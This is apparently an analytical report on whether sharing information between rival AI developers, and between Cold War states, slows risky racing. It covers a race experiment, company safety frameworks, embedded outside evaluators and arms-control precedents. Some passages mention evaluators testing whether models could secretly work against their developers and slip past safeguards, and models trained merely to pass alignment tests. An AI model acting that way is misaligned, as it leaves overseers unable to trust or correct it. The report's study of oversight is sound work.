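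Developers can also be wrong about how much they would gain by winning the race. According to ABC News, the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified at the Musk trial that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. If they are right, much racing rests on a mistake, but a rival could not correct it by explaining its plans. Evidence about how quickly other developers catch up with the leader would be more useful.

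### What players did when they could see their rival

Models assume that people respond sensibly to what they learn. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han observed how people actually behaved. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

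In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points.

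A winner could lose everything through a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. After each round, players could see both sides' choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, but they could not talk or announce plans.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Average share of unsafe choices |
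|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The difference between 60% and 90% was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation.

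The rules may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. If both players stayed safe for nine rounds, each would earn 59 points. A player who chose unsafe development once would win outright instead of tying. Even in the 90% group, that player would face only a 10% chance of a setback and could expect about 99 points. Players in every group therefore had a strong incentive to get ahead, and unsafe play does not show that anyone had misjudged the other player.

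The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In the simpler analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, enough to turn a 50% chance into a 70% one. In the fuller analyses, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the rival chose it, for a player who had just chosen safe development.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter with each step of lead, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the four analyses that included race position. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading any of the patterns as cause and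 effect.

Disclosing past conduct could spread caution or carelessness, if people respond to rivals as these players did. But the experiment cannot show whether disclosure makes a race safer, because every player saw their rival's record, leaving no group without disclosure for comparison. It also did not test the effect of sharing intentions, since no player learned what their rival intended to do next. The setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them, whereas an AI accident could harm everyone.

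### Rivals in the companies' own rules

Beliefs about rivals also affect safety through companies' own rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

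Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It planned to delay its own development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

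These rules make errors about rivals more harmful. A company that wrongly thought its competitors had dropped their safeguards might drop some of its own, although OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation should prevent it from acting on a rumor. Accurate information removes the excuse for relaxing safeguards if it shows that a rival is careful, but it can also provide that excuse by showing that the rival is careless. Anthropic's plan depends on knowing its place in the race, and a company that followed Musk's rule of overestimating competitors might never conclude that it was ahead.

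OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that the company will assist a safety-conscious rival with similar values instead of competing with it to build AGI. The Charter leaves the details to be worked out case by case, but says a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

To keep that promise, OpenAI would need capability information to know how close a rival was, and it would also need to know what the rival valued and how careful it was. The founders' emails suggest that judging a rival's values and caution would be hard. In 2017 the founders thought DeepMind was the most likely to win and that its leader might become a dictator. Under a promise like this one, their distrust would have disqualified DeepMind, the company most likely to trigger it. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise, even though several developers were close together at the frontier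 in 2026.

### What would settle the question

The founding emails record what one side believed. To find out whether that belief was wrong, historians would need DeepMind's plans from 2015 to 2018, especially what it intended to do with AGI if it succeeded.

Embedded evaluators could collect the missing records of what each of today's developers believed before an exchange of information and did after it. Before the exchange, each company would give its evaluator its own testing plan and a sealed forecast of how long its rivals would test their next models. If mistaken fear drives the race, companies that had underestimated their rivals' care should lengthen their tests after learning the rivals' actual plans, while companies that had forecast accurately should change little. If the rewards of winning drive it, neither group should change much. With so few frontier developers, the result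 would only be suggestive, and the evaluators would have to allow for other reasons a schedule might slip.

A modified version of the 2026 race could provide a cleaner laboratory test. Some pairs would play an assurance game and others a prisoner's dilemma. Within each game, some players would get no information about their rival, some would see the rival's past choices, and some would also hear the rival's plans. The experimenters would pay players for accurate guesses about their rival's next move, to see which players were mistaken.

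OpenAI and Anthropic could provide a little evidence now by releasing the estimates each presumably made of the other's training progress before they published their own records in late 2026. The estimates would show how wrong two leading rivals had been about each other's capabilities, though not about their intentions.

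## Whether a developer's promises can be checked and kept

A developer's promise to hold back isn't evidence by itself, because a developer that intends to race (a "racer") can make the same promise. It becomes evidence when the developer also does or allows something that a racer would be less likely to. Suppose a developer is 60% sure its rival will be cautious, and will hold back only if it is more than 67% sure. If 90% of cautious developers would admit an outside inspector but only 30% of racers would, learning that the rival has admitted one raises the developer's confidence to 82%, which is enough for it to hold back. But if inspectors see so little that 80% of racers would admit them too, its confidence rises only to 63%, and it races.

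### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

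Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. For the same reason, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture will evaluate models for a fee, although Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rivals have good reason to give less weight to a report that the developer being evaluated paid for or approved.

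*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, reports that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, though both had publicly promised them independence. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

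OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI may show them, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained models. Each has a specific task:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
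| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error | One training run, with a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

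Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

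Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

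These restrictions matter a great deal to a rival. Apollo can learn from training records whether a model tends to deceive people, but not whether executives plan to shorten the next round of tests because a competitor is about to release something. Evidence of such plans is most likely to be in messages and conversations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments among an embedded evaluator's tasks, so METR's team may be better placed to judge intentions than OpenAI's assessors are. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered everything it promised. He attributes this partly to intellectual property, which even a well-meaning developer wants to protect.

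### What rivals could learn from METR's report

METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that competitors may not see much of the evidence from an outside investigation. The evaluators explain that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The study began before Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and METR had weaker publication rights than the embedded team now has.

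Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Competitors could learn from the public version of the report that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They could also learn that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and that METR had seen no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the report revealed three unreleased models and the months in which Anthropic finished training them.

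Rivals could learn a lot about Anthropic's capabilities but almost nothing about its intentions. They could see that it was moving fast and had stronger models in reserve, but not what it would do if others slowed down. In a close race, knowing a competitor's capabilities without its intentions is more likely to alarm rivals than to reassure them.

The investigation did test one of Anthropic's own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of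 two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a competitor that relied on it would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the factor was below two.

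### What Anthropic gave up in November

Amodei outlined a federal law in his second essay, in November 2026. It had five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Anthropic's first voluntary steps included delaying pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks and waiting 14 days before using a new model in capability research.

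Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company whose models are improving this quickly, but it sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress, because its researchers could keep improving their methods while they waited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, another six weeks of work would make the postponed training run about 23% more efficient. Anthropic could also use the idle chips to serve customers.

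The 14-day wait slows progress even less, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new one would have made them 20% faster, they lose about three days of progress. Over six generations they lose about 17 days, rather than the 84 that Häggström counted. The wait may be more useful as time to examine a model before it is used to help build its successor.

Neither measure is so burdensome that only a careful company would adopt it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for care may be worth money to it. Suppose half of careful companies would announce such measures, and 40% of racers would too, for other reasons. An announcement would then raise the developer's confidence that its rival is careful from 60% to 65%, still just short of what it needs.

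Anthropic's longer record is mixed. A critic, Nathan Calvin, pointed to $500 billion in deals for computing power and a new safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied by listing choices that had cost the company something, including delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and filtering biological questions aggressively. He conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. A rival could reasonably infer from the computing deals that Anthropic does not plan to go slowly for long.

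Anthropic has also revised promises before. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth level of safety precautions before its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, the policy did not fully define the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had changed how the levels worked in 2024 and that the current policy described the relevant capabilities. Anthropic had not concealed the change, but a competitor relying on the original promise would have had to find the revision in the policy's published history. Even if an evaluator confirms that a company is following its current policy, rivals cannot be sure the policy will be the same in six months.

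### Whether a rival could verify the delay

Evaluators can see when Anthropic starts a training run, even though competitors cannot. METR has already published the months in which Anthropic finished training three secret models, without disclosing how Anthropic trained them, so METR could presumably publish a starting date too. It is harder to verify when the run would have started without the delay. To show that it had delayed a run by six weeks, Anthropic would need to have given the evaluator its schedule before deciding on the delay. Otherwise, a company that simply fell behind could present its lateness as caution.

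The waiting period is easier to check because evaluators need to know only when training ended and when researchers first used the model. A company could still evade it by letting researchers use an almost finished version or by classifying capability research as safety research, so evaluators would have to watch for both.

Other commitments give an evaluator nothing to measure. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can audit safety claims across the industry until companies write them in a structured form that evidence could prove wrong. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

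### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's first call to slow down. Cotra notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had slowed some of its reinforcement learning by September to work on safety. In November OpenAI released its perplexity record and proposed common limits. It also said it was making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

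Google took part in planning the Standards Authority, but in late November one of its leaders explained why it was releasing Gemini models faster. Neither Google nor OpenAI has publicly matched Anthropic's six-week delay or its 14-day wait. Anthropic's example may have encouraged OpenAI to disclose more, but OpenAI was also under pressure from its former employees, the White House accord and the attack on Hugging Face.

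### A bargain that enforces itself

Inspectors and sacrifices would matter less if each side had a continuing reason to keep its word. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager look for such an arrangement in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the agency that helps states with civilian nuclear technology while they forgo nuclear weapons. In their model, the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, and the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work.

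Two states do research over many rounds, and luck affects how fast each advances. Every advance brings some benefit, but some new technologies turn out to harm both states when either deploys them. The first state to reach transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the balance of power) gains a large advantage, and the other suffers a loss.

A simpler version with invented numbers shows why the gap between them matters. Suppose winning is worth 100. Everything the leader can share is worth 25 to the laggard, who would otherwise have to rediscover it, but the leader loses only 10 by sharing it. If the laggard stays out of the race, the leader is certain to win.

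| Laggard's chance of winning if it races | What the laggard gives up by staying out | What the leader gains if it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 40 | The laggard refuses, because 25 is not enough |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | Both accept |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | The leader refuses, because sharing would cost it 10 |

A laggard that is very close won't give up because it has too good a chance of winning, and a leader has no need to offer anything in return for restraint to a laggard so far behind that it poses little threat. Stafford and Trager find that both limits can apply when the rewards for coming first are high. When ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a leader can persuade any laggard to give up if it is far enough behind.

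The deal would collapse if the leader offered money instead of technology. In the middle row, if the leader paid the laggard 22 at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. If the leader paid in installments, the laggard would fall further behind every year until its chance of winning fell to 5%, and then the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it never agrees. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep sharing.

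Stafford and Trager also show that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. They reason that a leader can usually hide a discovery only by not selling anything based on it, which makes hiding expensive. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because a leader can benefit from a secret discovery by using it to help make the next one. Anthropic's unreleased models earned no money from customers, but its researchers used them to speed up their own work.

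Frontier developers would also struggle to meet the model's conditions. The leading American companies are probably too close for any of them to accept second place. A Chinese developer might be the right distance behind, but American companies are trying to stop such developers from copying their AI models, and a laggard that can already copy them has less reason to accept restraint in exchange for technology. The laggard must also be able to give up the dangerous work while using the rest of the technology. A state can run a nuclear power plant without building a bomb, but the methods that make an AI model better at programming also make it better at AI research.

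### What a pacing agreement would measure

An evaluator can check a date more easily than a level of capability. Computing power is an imperfect substitute for capability, even though chips can be counted. A limit that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that, by Kaplan's account, advanced the frontier. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a fixed limit allows the equivalent of 36 times as much training after two years. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting it could slow developers without holding them to a particular level of capability.

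Tests of ability can also fail to measure progress once scores near the maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4, but only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Under a pacing agreement based on this test, models would have seemed to barely improve after GPT-4, even though they kept improving at other things.

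Developers can combine many tests into an index, as Anthropic does, but Anthropic's index relies mostly on tests that outsiders cannot run. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the research organization of that name, explains that scores on Anthropic's index are not directly comparable with those on Epoch's public index. A rival that learns Anthropic's index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before therefore cannot place its own models on the same scale. Perplexity scores are similarly hard to compare if each company tests its models on its own text.

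Amodei's proposed speed limits depend on how far AI has taken over AI research, which is harder still to measure. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development but contributes to more than 90%. Whether a limit of 50% automation had been passed would therefore depend on whether it covered only the work that AI leads or all the work to which it contributes. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that capabilities were improving only about twice as fast as before.

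Google's statements about AI's role in its progress show how confusing a developer's claims can be to a rival. In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability was rising steadily. The company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

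Both statements may be true. Google could have changed its methods in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu could have been counting help that the October figures left out. But a competitor deciding whether Google was near a limit on automated research would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two statements. An evaluator could determine whether Google was near the limit only after Google and its rivals had agreed on what to count.

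### What a check gives away

The information needed to verify a promise is often much more sensitive than the answer:

| Promise | What an evaluator would need to see | What a full public report would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using a new model in research | The end of training and records of the model's use | When a new model was ready |
| Postpone pretraining by six weeks | An earlier schedule and the actual starting date | When to expect the next generation |
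| Stay below a capability limit | Scores for unreleased models on an agreed test | How close the developer is to its rivals |
| Keep AI from running research by itself | Records of who directed which work | How the developer has automated its research |

An evaluator could avoid most of this exposure by reporting only whether the company had kept its promise. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence, so the evaluator's independence and breadth of access would matter even more.

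One evaluator could also work inside several companies, apply the same definition to all of them, and tell each whether the others were complying. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved what it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, whether or not anyone had released a new model. That schedule suits a pacing agreement better than testing only before release.

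But an evaluator in that position would hold the secrets of several competitors at once. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A successful theft could give a rival one developer's methods and speed up the race that the inspections were meant to slow. Anthropic's refusal to show evaluators its model architecture limits that damage. It is also easier to defend than OpenAI's refusal to show them Slack, because an evaluator can check a promise to wait without knowing how a model works, but may miss a plan to break that promise if it cannot read what employees tell one another.

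## What exchange did between rival states

Governments had to decide what to tell a feared rival long before AI companies did, and some of their arrangements have lasted half a century. Most were meant to prevent accidental war rather than to slow an arms race. The best evidence about the pace of an arms race comes from a case in which the two sides told each other almost nothing true.

### The missile gap

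In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 long-range missiles in the early 1960s, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about mass production. In August 1960 the Americans recovered their first satellite photographs of Soviet territory. Over the next year, analysts did not find the missile bases they had expected. By September 1961 the official estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was only a handful.

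The photographs corrected a mistake about Soviet capabilities without Soviet help, but the American build-up did not slow. President Kennedy had expanded the missile programs that spring, and the United States went from a few dozen long-range land-based missiles in 1961 to 1,054 in 1967. It then stopped adding launchers, well below the number some Air Force leaders wanted. Knowing the Soviet total may have helped civilian officials refuse more missiles, though the cost would have helped too.

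Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who ordered most of these missiles, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about the forces the Soviets planned to build. The satellites showed him what the Soviet Union had, but not how many more missiles it would build. Missiles took years to produce, so he had to guess at future Soviet forces, and he guessed high. He had an obvious interest in blaming poor information, but his account fits the distinction between capabilities and intentions.

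The news had a different effect in Moscow, where leaders kept building missiles after learning that they were far behind and that the United States knew it. McNamara's deputy publicly announced the American lead in October 1961, which showed Soviet leaders that their bluff had failed. The next year they sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think they did so partly to make up for the shortage of long-range missiles at home. They then built long-range missiles fast enough to pass the American total around 1970. The announcement does not fully explain this buildup, because humiliation in the Cuban crisis gave them another reason to build.

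### A telephone line that was a teleprinter

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which used teleprinters so that each side could read and translate exactly what the other had written. The link carried unverified statements of intention.

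American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He told the Soviets over the hotline that the planes were going only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so they could compare his explanation with what the planes did.

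The link was less useful when one side had decided to deceive the other. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader. Carter publicly called the answer false, and relations worsened.

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that the hotline helped, because they had not fought one before it was set up in 1963 either. The hotline had no visible effect on the arms race. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and 1986.

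### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often trailed each other at close range, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns. According to a historian's account summarized by the U.S. Naval Institute, this happened because the Soviet navy was growing and the Vietnam War brought the two fleets close together. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviets accepted in 1970. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed of the negotiations, which took two sessions of nine days, to naval staffs discussing practical matters. The talks left out encounters between submarines at American insistence.

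Under the agreement of May 1972, captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations, avoid simulating attacks and signal what they were about to do. The navies also promised to warn of dangerous exercises and to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement needed no inspectors because crews could see whether the other ship had kept the rules.

Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012), an article on using the Incidents at Sea agreement as a model for relations with China. The Naval Historical Foundation's book review *Incidents at Sea* counts more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies between 1972 and 2016. That averages about seven a year, so either the number kept falling or the two counts define an incident differently, and they cannot be combined into one trend.

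The agreement may not fully explain the early decline. The negotiators met as their governments were preparing for President Nixon's visit to Moscow, so relations were already improving. American forces also left Vietnam in 1973, which gave the fleets fewer reasons to crowd each other.

A case from September 1983 is more persuasive. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust began with a lie* (2016) describes how the United States protested through the agreement's procedure. The American admiral commanding in the Pacific recalled that he told the Soviets to "cut it out" and they did. This is one participant's memory, but relations were so bad that year that goodwill is unlikely to explain why the Soviets stopped.

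The agreement did not stop deliberate pressure. In 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in waters the Soviet Union claimed. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports that a Russian attack plane came within an estimated 30 feet of an American destroyer in April 2016, and that the two navies reaffirmed the agreement two months later. The navies were still holding their yearly review in 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Neither navy had agreed to build fewer ships, and the Soviet fleet kept growing after 1972.

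The 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China borrowed the yearly meetings from the U.S.-Soviet agreement, but the U.S. Naval Institute notes that it left out the system of signals that American and Soviet crews used with each other. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. Signals might have helped the two crews, but they would not have resolved China's objection to the surveillance itself.

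### Notice of army exercises

An army on exercise can look like an army preparing to attack. In November 1983, Able Archer, a NATO exercise in which commanders practiced releasing nuclear weapons, alarmed some Soviet officials, although historians disagree about how alarmed they were.

In September 1986, 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed to give at least 42 days' notice of exercises involving 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They also agreed to invite observers to exercises with 17,000 troops or more, and to publish a calendar of the coming year's exercises. For the first time the Soviet Union accepted inspections it could not refuse, and in August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of information about forces, new weapons and budgets. It also let a state worried by unusual troop movements demand an explanation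 within 48 hours.

Large exercises became rare in Europe during the 1990s, and a surprise attack came to seem much less likely. Most of this would probably have happened anyway. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since 1985, withdrew troops from Eastern Europe, the Soviet-led military alliance dissolved, and a separate treaty required both sides to destroy thousands of tanks. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors because of Gorbachev's policy, but doing so still gave Western governments better evidence of his intentions than his speeches did, because a Soviet leader who planned an attack would have been reluctant to let American officers watch his army.

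The rules also had a weakness that matters for any limit on AI training. They were based on numbers of soldiers and tanks, so Able Archer would have been too small to require notice by itself, even though what it rehearsed frightened people. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for a joint exercise, just under the number at which later versions of the document required them to invite observers. Western governments believed the real figure was much higher.

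Ukraine used the Vienna Document in February 2022 to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded within two weeks. Its silence gave some warning, but satellites and spies had already provided a clearer one. The exchange stopped working once Russia no longer cared about looking peaceful.

### Declarations that hid a weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations about high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and relevant research. Five years later they added vaccine factories and past weapons programs to the declarations.

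About 20 of more than 100 members filed a declaration in the first year, and for more than three decades fewer than half did so in a typical year. Many governments let only other members read their declarations. Because so many harmless countries failed to file, a missing declaration gave no reason for suspicion, whereas the few who refused would have stood out if nearly everyone had filed.

The bigger problem was that states could file misleading reports, which higher participation would not have fixed. The Soviet Union filed, but it presented its military laboratories as defensive while it ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat, and had expanded in the 1970s, just after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory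 in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

The exchange of documents exposed none of this. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. American and British officials then pressed Gorbachev in private and visited four sites in 1991, where their hosts obstructed them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russia's declaration that year gave few details, and a later agreement on mutual visits broke down.

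The declarations probably did not reassure anyone much, because the United States had been publicly accusing the Soviet Union since 1980. They also failed to correct the mistaken Soviet belief that the United States still had a secret weapons program. Nixon had ended the American program in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, but Soviet officials took this for a trick. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* that he believed in a secret American program until he toured the American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that said otherwise. Their budgets depended on a dangerous rival, so they had little use for evidence that the American program had ended.

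### Do such measures work in general?

Researchers at the University of Tübingen collected 303 treaties and international organizations that served as confidence-building measures between 1945 and 2006. The university's *CBM Dataset Manual* defines these measures as steps that both sides take and that reduce the potential for military surprise. The dataset covers 125 pairs of rivals, observed every year, for 5,959 observations.

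The definition comes from a theory of why states fight even though a settlement would spare both the losses of war. One reason is that a state may gain more from a surprise attack than from negotiating. Advance notice of troop movements reduces that advantage, so it can make both sides safer even if neither trusts the other more.

The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* rates each measure on a five-point scale of expected effectiveness, meaning how much a treaty ought to help given its terms. Researchers have to compare rivals that signed with rivals that did not to learn whether the measures actually prevent conflict, and that comparison can be badly misleading.

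Suppose relations are improving between 40 pairs of rivals and worsening between 60. Crises break out in 10% of the improving pairs and 40% of the worsening pairs, whether or not they sign an agreement. If 30 improving pairs and 10 worsening pairs sign, the 40 signers have 7 crises (17.5%) and the 60 non-signers have 21 (35%). The agreements appear to halve the risk only because improving pairs were more likely to sign. Agreements can also look less effective than they are, since a frightening crisis may drive the most hostile pairs to sign, as it did with the hotline.

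Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing pairs of states whose relations were moving in the same direction, or by looking at how an agreement performs after relations sour, when goodwill can no longer explain its success. By that second test, the Incidents at Sea agreement did well in 1983 and the Vienna Document did badly in 2022. The difference may lie in what the stronger side wanted, since Russia sought control of Ukraine in 2022, while neither navy had much to gain from a collision in 1983.

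### The United States and China in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began an exchange. An earlier attempt had ended after one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, where officials discussed the risks of AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

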